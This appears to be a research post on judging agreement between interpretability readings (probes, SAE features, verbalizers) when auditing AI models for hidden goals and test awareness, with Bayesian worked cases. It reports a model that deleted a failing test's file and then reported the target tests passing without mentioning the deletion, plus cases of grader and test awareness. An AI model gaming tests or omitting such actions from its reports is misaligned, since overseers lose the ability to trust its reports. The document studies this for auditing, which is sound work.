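The equations count most of the joint false alarms as detections of a real goal. The estimates also fit the data perfectly, because six unknowns can always be adjusted to match six numbers, so the team would see no sign of the mistake. If two readings always agreed, they would appear to make no errors.

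Vacek (1985) and other statisticians showed that estimates are biased unless researchers account for dependence. Tovar and Achcar list Vacek's paper among many that measure the dependence by the covariance between the tests, as the formula above does. The size of the bias depends on where the dependence comes from. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) reports simulations in which the bias was generally small, even when a hidden factor had a moderate effect on both tests. The largest covariance came from a two-valued factor with a very strong effect on both, which is what the worked case assumes. The dependence in an audit could fall anywhere between these two cases.

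With a third reading, tests on a single population give seven numbers for seven unknowns, but solving for them still assumes that the readings' errors are independent. If only two of the three share errors, their frequent agreement makes them look more accurate than they are and makes the third look less accurate than it is. If the team had built its probe and its feature from the same prompt pairs, it might conclude that the verbalizer was the weak method and drop it, even though the verbalizer added the most evidence.

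Adding covariances to the model would address this but introduce more unknowns. *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001) says that standard estimation then needs at least four tests. As an alternative, the paper offers a Bayesian analysis, in which prior information makes up for the missing data. The audit team could get that information from a modest number of planted-goal models, by using them to estimate a plausible range for c and k. The team would then apply that range to ordinary models. The result would depend heavily on the range, but the team would have stated that range openly.

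No version of the method can distinguish a goal from a topic either. If all the readings respond to the topic of grading, the equations will estimate how well the readings detect that topic.

### The dispute over varied evidence

Philosophers have long argued about when agreement between methods confirms a claim. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) gives the classic argument for treating such agreement as confirmation. A result is robust if several independent methods produce it. Wimsatt compares a chain of reasoning, which fails if any step fails, with parallel methods, which mislead only if all of them fail. If each of m independent methods fails with probability p₀, they all fail with probability p₀ᵐ, which shrinks quickly as m grows.

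If a model lacks the goal, the probability that three independent readings with 10 percent false-alarm rates are all positive is 0.1 percent. The probability that the model lacks the goal after three such positives is higher, at 3.6 percent, because the goal was rare to begin with. Wimsatt's argument still correctly explains why independent agreement is such strong evidence.

Wimsatt also warns of "illusory robustness", which occurs when methods only seem to be independent. His example is group selection, the idea that evolution can favour some groups of organisms over others. Twelve mathematical models, built by biologists both for and against the idea, suggested that it rarely matters, but experiments with flour beetles found a strong effect. The biologist Michael Wade then identified five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which counted against group selection. Every model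 made at least three of them. Wimsatt blames shared habits of simplification, which led researchers with different opinions to the same mistake. Models used for labelling could also share mistakes in this way, even if they come from different developers.

Ian Hacking similarly argued in 1983, as Schupbach summarises in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, that we have more reason to believe in a tiny structure if we can see it through different types of microscope. Light and electron microscopes form images by different physical processes, so they are unlikely to produce the same false image. Three methods that read the same activation are more like three people looking through one microscope than like three types of microscope.

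Using different techniques is not enough to ensure that agreement raises confidence. Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, distinguish methods that rely on different materials, assumptions or theories from methods that are probabilistically independent. They show that several pieces of evidence from methods of the first kind can together confirm a claim less than a single piece would. The five unanimous readings that gave 26 percent, compared with 30 percent for one, are an example.

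#### Can less independent evidence be better?

More independence does not always make agreement stronger evidence. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) found that two positive reports from one instrument can confirm a hypothesis more than one positive report from each of two independent instruments. In their model, an instrument is reliable with probability r, in which case it always gives the right answer. Otherwise, it gives a positive result with probability a, whatever the truth.

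Two reports from one instrument can raise confidence more than reports from two instruments if (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than 0.5. In one example, both a and r are 0.2 and the hypothesis starts at 50 percent. Two reports from one instrument raise it to 80 percent, while reports from two instruments raise it to 77 percent. An unreliable instrument rarely gives two positives in a row, so a repeated positive suggests that the instrument is reliable. If the team initially has little confidence in the instrument, this evidence of reliability can matter more than independence.

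In the worked case, the readings are accurate enough that two positives from independent instruments raise confidence more than two from the same instrument. A detection rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent correspond to r = 0.7 and a = 1/3, so (1 − a)(1 − r) is 0.2. Two independent positives raise confidence to 77 percent, and two from a single instrument raise it to 54 percent. But with a weaker reading, where r = 0.3 and a = 0.1, two positives from one instrument would raise confidence to 70 percent, and two from independent instruments would raise it to only 60 percent.

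Claveau (2013) objects in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that unreliable methods in science are rarely random. A researcher who computes a misleading correlation twice from the same data will get the same answer both times, so the repetition shows nothing. Claveau therefore changed the model so that an unreliable source is always biased in one direction. In this version, a second report that shares the first one's bias adds no evidence, and independent sources are always better. In the worked case, any number of positives from one such source would leave the probability at 30 percent.

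The right model depends on what the team repeats. Running a fixed probe again on the same activation gives the same score, as Claveau's model assumes. Sampling a second description from a verbalizer is a little closer to Bovens and Hartmann's model, because invented details may change between samples. But if the verbalizer has learned to mention graders whenever it describes a difficult task, the second description will probably repeat the error.

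Most real sources are neither fully independent nor fully dependent, so Claveau also modelled the cases in between. The variable d runs from 0, for sources that are always reliable or biased together, to 1, for independent ones. In the notation used here, the likelihood ratio for two positives is

(1 − 2v + v¹⁺ᵈ) / u¹⁺ᵈ

where u = (1 − r)a is the probability that a source is biased towards a positive report, and v = (1 − r)(1 − a) is the probability that it is biased towards a negative one. For the worked case, u is 0.1 and v is 0.2. The probability of the goal rises steadily with d, from 30 percent at 0 to 53 percent at 0.5 and 77 percent at 1.

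| Two positive readings in the worked case | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64 | 77% |
| One source that is random when unreliable (Bovens and Hartmann) | 22 | 54% |
| Partly dependent, d = 0.5 (Claveau) | 22 | 53% |
| Shared source of false alarms in 5% of goal-free cases | 12 | 39% |
| One source with a fixed bias (Claveau) | 8 | 30% |

Claveau found that more independence between sources can reduce confirmation, but only if the probability that a source is reliable is below 0.18. If such a source is also likely to be biased towards positive reports, a second positive report can lower confidence in the claim. An auditor who trusts a reading that little should probably improve it before working out how to combine it with others.

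The general principle is still disputed. Claveau and Grenier later concluded that it is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions, while Landes (2021) replied that Claveau's counterexamples disappear under a different measure of partial independence. Lehtinen notes that philosophers still disagree about what, if anything, robustness confirms. For readings as accurate as those in the worked case, the disagreement has little practical effect, because independent readings count for more under all of these models and the likely size of the shared error matters far more than the choice of model.

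#### Ruling out a rival explanation

Schupbach argues that we should judge agreeing results by whether each one rules out a competing explanation, not by whether they are independent. The main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw it in pollen from one plant and suspected that the pollen's unusual shape was responsible. Brown then saw the same motion in other pollen, which ruled out the shape, and later in powdered minerals, which ruled out a life force. These experiments were far from independent, since they shared most of their equipment and could have failed for many of the same reasons. They were still convincing because each one eliminated an explanation that the previous ones had left open.

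On this account, a new method is useful if the favoured claim predicts a positive result and a remaining rival claim predicts a negative one. How much a positive result raises confidence depends on how plausible the rival claim was and how well it explained the earlier evidence.

In the worked case, three positive readings with a shared source have three possible explanations: the model has the goal (35 percent), the shared source caused three false positives (65 percent), or the three false positives arose independently (0.2 percent). A fourth reading with the same weakness would not help rule out the shared source, and a positive result would lower the probability of the goal to 30 percent.

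Suppose the shared source is the task's resemblance to a test. The team could set a task that doesn't look like a test and lets the model raise its score by doing the work badly. Assume that a model with the goal would do so 80 percent of the time, and a model whose readings had only reflected the resemblance would do so 5 percent of the time. If the model does, the probability that it has the goal rises from 35 to 90 percent. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 10 percent. Here, one well-chosen test provides more evidence than any number of further readings of the old kind, even if it isn't independent of them in every respect.

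Schupbach's account fits audits well, but it works only for rival explanations that someone has thought of. Suppose a second shared source, which the new test does not rule out, produces positive results in another 1 percent of cases where the model lacks the goal. The probability after a successful test would then be about 63 percent instead of 90. Rival explanations can also both be true, since a model can want high scores while working on a task that looks like a test. Schupbach still counts them as competitors, because once the task's resemblance to a test explains the readings, the readings no longer give the team a reason to believe the model has the goal.

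## Handling disagreement and choosing further evidence

During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test. The model deleted that test's file, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It then reported that the five target tests passed, without mentioning the deletion.

The model's visible text never mentioned grading, but Anthropic found that verbalizer descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10 percent of tokens. Just after the deletion, the descriptions included "grading will check this" and "concern about deletion consequences and grading". The SAE results only partly matched these descriptions. A feature related to self-aware rule-breaking was active as the model deleted the file, and other features suggested that the model represented the action as possibly illegal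 or harmful, but Anthropic found no feature for awareness of a grader.

Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer because its explanations agreed across so many tokens, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the relevant feature. Both reasons have some support. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more often true, and the hidden-objective audits showed that an SAE can lack a feature for the concept an auditor needs.

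However, the finding about recurring claims concerned facts about a passage, not a model's reasoning. The 10 percent of tokens came from a single transcript, whose system prompt included the line "Most of your reward comes from making the failing tests pass". The verbalizer's text could have repeatedly reflected that line. Anthropic acknowledges that the model presumably knew it would be graded, and says it did not test whether this affected the output. The case is decent evidence that the activations represented grading, but weak evidence that the model deleted the file to get a better grade.

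### A test that cannot fail

If Anthropic had found an active grader feature, most readers would have counted it as supporting evidence. But if an active feature supports a claim and an inactive one shows only that the SAE is inadequate, no SAE result can count against the claim.

In the worked case, 5 percent of models have the goal. A positive reading raises the probability to 30 percent, and a negative one lowers it to 1.2 percent. Weighted by how often each result occurs, the average stays at 5 percent, as it should. If the team ignores every negative reading, the average rises to 8.3 percent, so merely running the check tends to make the team more confident that a model has the goal.

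The SAE may still lack the feature, and the team can allow for this by estimating the chance in advance. Suppose the verbalizer has already raised the probability to 30 percent, and the SAE's errors are independent of the verbalizer's. If the team is sure that the SAE has a usable feature, finding it inactive lowers the probability to 9 percent. If the team thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the SAE has one, the probability falls to 21 percent. It stays at 30 percent only if the team is certain that the SAE has no such feature, in which case there was no reason to run the SAE.

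The problem came up again in June 2026, when Anthropic could not measure grader awareness in Mythos 5 with SAEs. It suggested that the SAEs lacked the relevant features or that its method of interpreting features was inadequate. This time it also used other methods, including probes built from short prompts that said the assistant was writing code, with or without mentioning training or grading. In the environments where grader awareness was common, probe scores were higher on transcripts in which the verbalizer's text showed it.

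The probes read the same 50 tokens per transcript as the verbalizer, so the two could share errors. A steering experiment added more evidence. When Anthropic steered the model away from grader awareness, its reward fell, and it less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed instructions. These changes could easily have failed to appear, even if the verbalizer had mentioned graders everywhere. Anthropic ran these experiments on a somewhat different version of the model and found that the effects were mostly superficial.

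### When the verbalizer finds less than the model writes

A disagreement sometimes shows that the verbalizer missed something. In the blackmail evaluation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found test awareness less often in the verbalizer's text than in Opus 4.6's own written output. If the verbalizer had caught every case, its rate should have been at least as high.

The researchers attribute this mainly to sampling only 50 random tokens from each long response. If the open statement took up 1 percent of a response, a sample of 50 tokens would include none of it 61 percent of the time. With 300 tokens, the number Anthropic later used for Mythos 5, this would happen 5 percent of the time.

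Sampling can't be the whole explanation, because the verbalizer missed the awareness even right beside the model's open statement of it. The information may have been weak at that layer, or the verbalizer may have failed to express it. The miss was detectable here because the model had stated its awareness. Without that statement, a team could have taken the same low rate as evidence that the model suspected nothing.

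For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared three measures of test awareness: verbalizer text, probes, and the model's own rating, given afterwards, of how likely the transcript was to be a test. All three were higher for tests than for real use, and higher for more suspicious scenarios, but they correlated only weakly with one another. These findings are compatible, because two measures that each correlate at 0.5 with suspiciousness can have any correlation with each other from −0.5 to 1.

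On tests derived from real coding sessions, the probe scores were about the same as in real use, but the verbalizer and the ratings still showed markedly more awareness. A developer with only the probes would have concluded that these tests were realistic. Anthropic left open whether the three methods measure different aspects of awareness or whether some of them are noisy or flawed. That seems right, since the data gave no reason to trust one method over the others.

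### Rules to set in advance

Before taking any readings, a team should write down when a missing signal counts as a negative, which reading covers which concept, and what result would lower its confidence.

A missing signal should count as evidence only if the reading detects the concept in cases where the team knows it is present. To check the SAE in the deleted-tests case, for example, the team could add a sentence to similar transcripts saying that a strict automatic grader will mark the code. If no feature responds, the team should drop the SAE for this concept. If a feature responds there but not in the original transcript, that counts against the claim, and counts more when the detection rate is higher. With a 10 percent false-alarm rate, a missing signal has a likelihood ratio of 0.22 if the reading detects 80 percent of known cases, but 0.89 if it detects only 20 percent.

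The known cases must also match the audit in layer, tokens and method. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) shows this in experiments on the small model Qwen3-8B. For six versions of the model that were hiding a secret word, the verbalizer revealed the word more reliably from earlier layers than from the layer it was trained on. The word also appeared far more often in descriptions of the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. Averaging activations over a longer stretch of text, which saves money on long transcripts, therefore made the word harder to find.

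By contrast, averaging helped when Qwen invented a fact because a tool was broken, since signs of the invention appeared throughout the invented passage. It stopped helping once the averaged stretch was longer than the passage. A team looking for a brief thought about a grader should therefore read single tokens, but can average when looking for a sustained pretence. The version of the verbalizer also matters, because Bazzani and Mossing found that longer training improved reconstruction but made the descriptions less likely to reveal when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem.

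It is also important to list what each reading can cover. An SAE may have features for tests and for deletion but none for the compound idea that a grader will penalise the deletion. A verbalizer can express that idea but may get the details wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on one published verbalizer, using its reconstructor to score how well descriptions fitted an activation. The correct description scored higher than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it scored higher than a fluent description with one false claim only 60.2 percent of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the second result is not clearly better than chance.

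The false claims in that test were about the conversation, which anyone can check, and Denamganaï did not test claims about the model's own processing. Until someone does, a verbalizer's text is better evidence that the model is thinking about grading than that it fears the grader or hopes to fool it.

Neither an SAE nor a verbalizer gives good evidence of what the model would have done under other conditions. Bazzani and Mossing had a judge read verbalizer text and decide whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen's wrong answer. Scores stopped improving early in training, and changes to the verbalizer's design didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little of this information. They cite a finding by Karvonen and colleagues that activation-based tools predicted the effect of a changed prompt no better than the transcript alone. To learn whether Mythos Preview would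 have kept the test file without a reward, the team should delete the line about reward and run the task again many times.

The team should state how much a given result would lower its confidence, such as "an inactive feature lowers the probability from 30 to 9 percent". It should also judge an instrument by the same standard whether or not it agrees with the others. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic counted matches between its noisy evaluation-awareness probe and the verbalizer as support, although the two were only weakly correlated. If noise explains why two readings usually differ, it may also explain some of their matches.

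### Evidence that could fail for a different reason

When methods disagree, or when their agreement may come from a shared error, the team needs evidence that wouldn't go wrong in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used three checks that differ greatly in this respect.

#### Searching the training data

An early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. Anthropic found that a feature for Russia became active at the word "next", before any direct cue. At the same word, an activation oracle, which writes free-form descriptions as a verbalizer does, produced the description "the text opens with Russian". The two readings agreed on the theme, but the text actually opened in English.

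Because the references to Russian came so early, the researchers suspected faulty training data before they found the translated prompts with untranslated answers.

Searching the training data is the most independent of the three checks. A fault in an activation or a bad feature label could not have put the mismatched pairs there, and the search could have found nothing. It relies on the original readings only for the hypothesis about what to look for. A search for almost any odd pattern in a huge collection of text may find something, so the researchers could also search for mismatched pairs in languages the model never switched to. Retraining without the mismatched pairs would show whether they caused the behaviour.

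#### Tracing the cause of an answer

In another test, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 as the tool's result and didn't mention the conflict. Anthropic found active features related to bugs and deception, and investigated whether the model meant to deceive the user.

An attribution graph estimates which features contributed to an output and through which connections. Here it showed that the model had already worked out the answer while reading the question. A feature for numbers ending in 91, produced by that earlier calculation, outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool's result. The model had apparently repeated its own answer instead of the tool's, with no sign of a plan to deceive.

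The deception features were active after the model wrote 491. Descriptions of the tokens after the answer also mentioned deception, including "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response". Both may have correctly indicated that the model registered a discrepancy, but it would have been wrong to conclude from their agreement that the model aimed to deceive when it chose the answer.

The graph was a real test because it could have shown deception features driving the answer, but it supported a more innocent explanation. However, it shares more with the original readings than a search of the training data does, because it covers the same transcript and depends on learned features and their labels. It can therefore miss a cause for which no feature exists. If Anthropic had traced the deleted test file this way, a missing grader feature would probably have been missing from the graph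 too. A graph is also an estimate, which intervening on the relevant features could confirm.

#### Making a test seem more or less likely

To check the verbalizer's evidence of test awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied how much the situation seemed like a test. They first compared 16 evaluations with real use. On 10 of the 16 evaluations, the verbalizer's text showed test awareness in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The rate was 4 percent for transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool (the 2 in 50 mentioned earlier).

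The 5 percent threshold is meant to be just above this background rate. But with so few transcripts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the background rate runs from about 0.5 to 14 percent, so an evaluation whose rate is only slightly above the threshold may not differ from real use.

Next, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. The researchers also steered the model towards or away from test awareness on six evaluations. Measured awareness moved in the expected direction on all six, including some where the model never mentioned a test.

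These results show that the measure responds to the right things, but they rely on the same verbalizer and judge as the original reading. A verbalizer that only described the passage would also mention exams less often once the exam format was gone, and a text-only reader would probably show the same drop. The steering result is partly circular, because the researchers added a direction associated with testing to the activations that the verbalizer then read. Such a direction can also have other effects. Anthropic cites a finding by Aranguri and Bloom that a similar direction may make a model friendlier and more conversational.

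The same manipulations would provide more independent evidence if researchers measured their effect on the model's behaviour. In the June audit, Anthropic suppressed three directions related to test awareness in Mythos 5. Suppressing one made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. However, some control directions, built from sentences such as one about a train arriving or leaving, had comparable effects on misbehaviour. The evidence is therefore weak, but an error by the verbalizer could not have produced it.

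| Check | What it shares with the original reading | How it could fail separately |
|---|---|---|
| Search of the training data | The hypothesis | The examples do not exist |
| Attribution graph | The transcript, learned features and their labels | Other features turn out to drive the answer |
| Altered situations, measured by behaviour | The choice of situations, and sometimes the direction used | Behaviour does not change |
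| Altered situations, measured by the verbalizer | The verbalizer, the judge and much of the text | The verbalizer's text does not change |

The checks are ordered by how independent they are, but a team should also consider which claim each one tests. Faulty training data can explain a model's belief about a user's language, but it may not explain a goal that arose by accident. The most useful check for a goal is usually to put the model in a new situation where pursuing the goal and doing the job properly lead to different actions.

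### A template for reporting a goal reading

The template below places the claim on the ladder from representation to lasting goal, and includes the readings that found nothing. The example is invented and uses the earlier joint-error table for the probe and the verbalizer. Together, their two positives have a likelihood ratio of 7.3. The inactive feature has a ratio of 0.78, assuming independent errors and a 10 percent false-alarm rate. The behavioural check has a ratio of 16, using the earlier rates of 80 percent with the goal and 5 percent without it.

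| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim, written in advance | Lasting goal: in different tasks, the model raises its score even when this makes the work worse |
| The readings and their settings | Grader probe, SAE feature and verbalizer text; one middle layer; 300 random tokens per transcript |
| Detection rates in known cases | Probe 70%, verbalizer 70%, feature 30% |
| What the readings share | Activations, transcripts and related labelling models |
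| Joint errors | Probe and verbalizer: 3 joint false alarms in 40 clean models. Feature: not measured |
| All results | Probe and verbalizer positive, feature inactive |
| Rules changed after seeing the data | None |
| Further check | A task that does not look like a test, where bad work scores higher. The model did bad work |
| What the check shares with the readings | The model and the team's hypothesis |
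| Probability of the claim | 5% at the start, 23% after the readings, 83% after the check |
| Uncertainty from having only 40 clean models | 64% to 96% |
| Result that would have lowered confidence | Good work on the new task, which would have given 6% |
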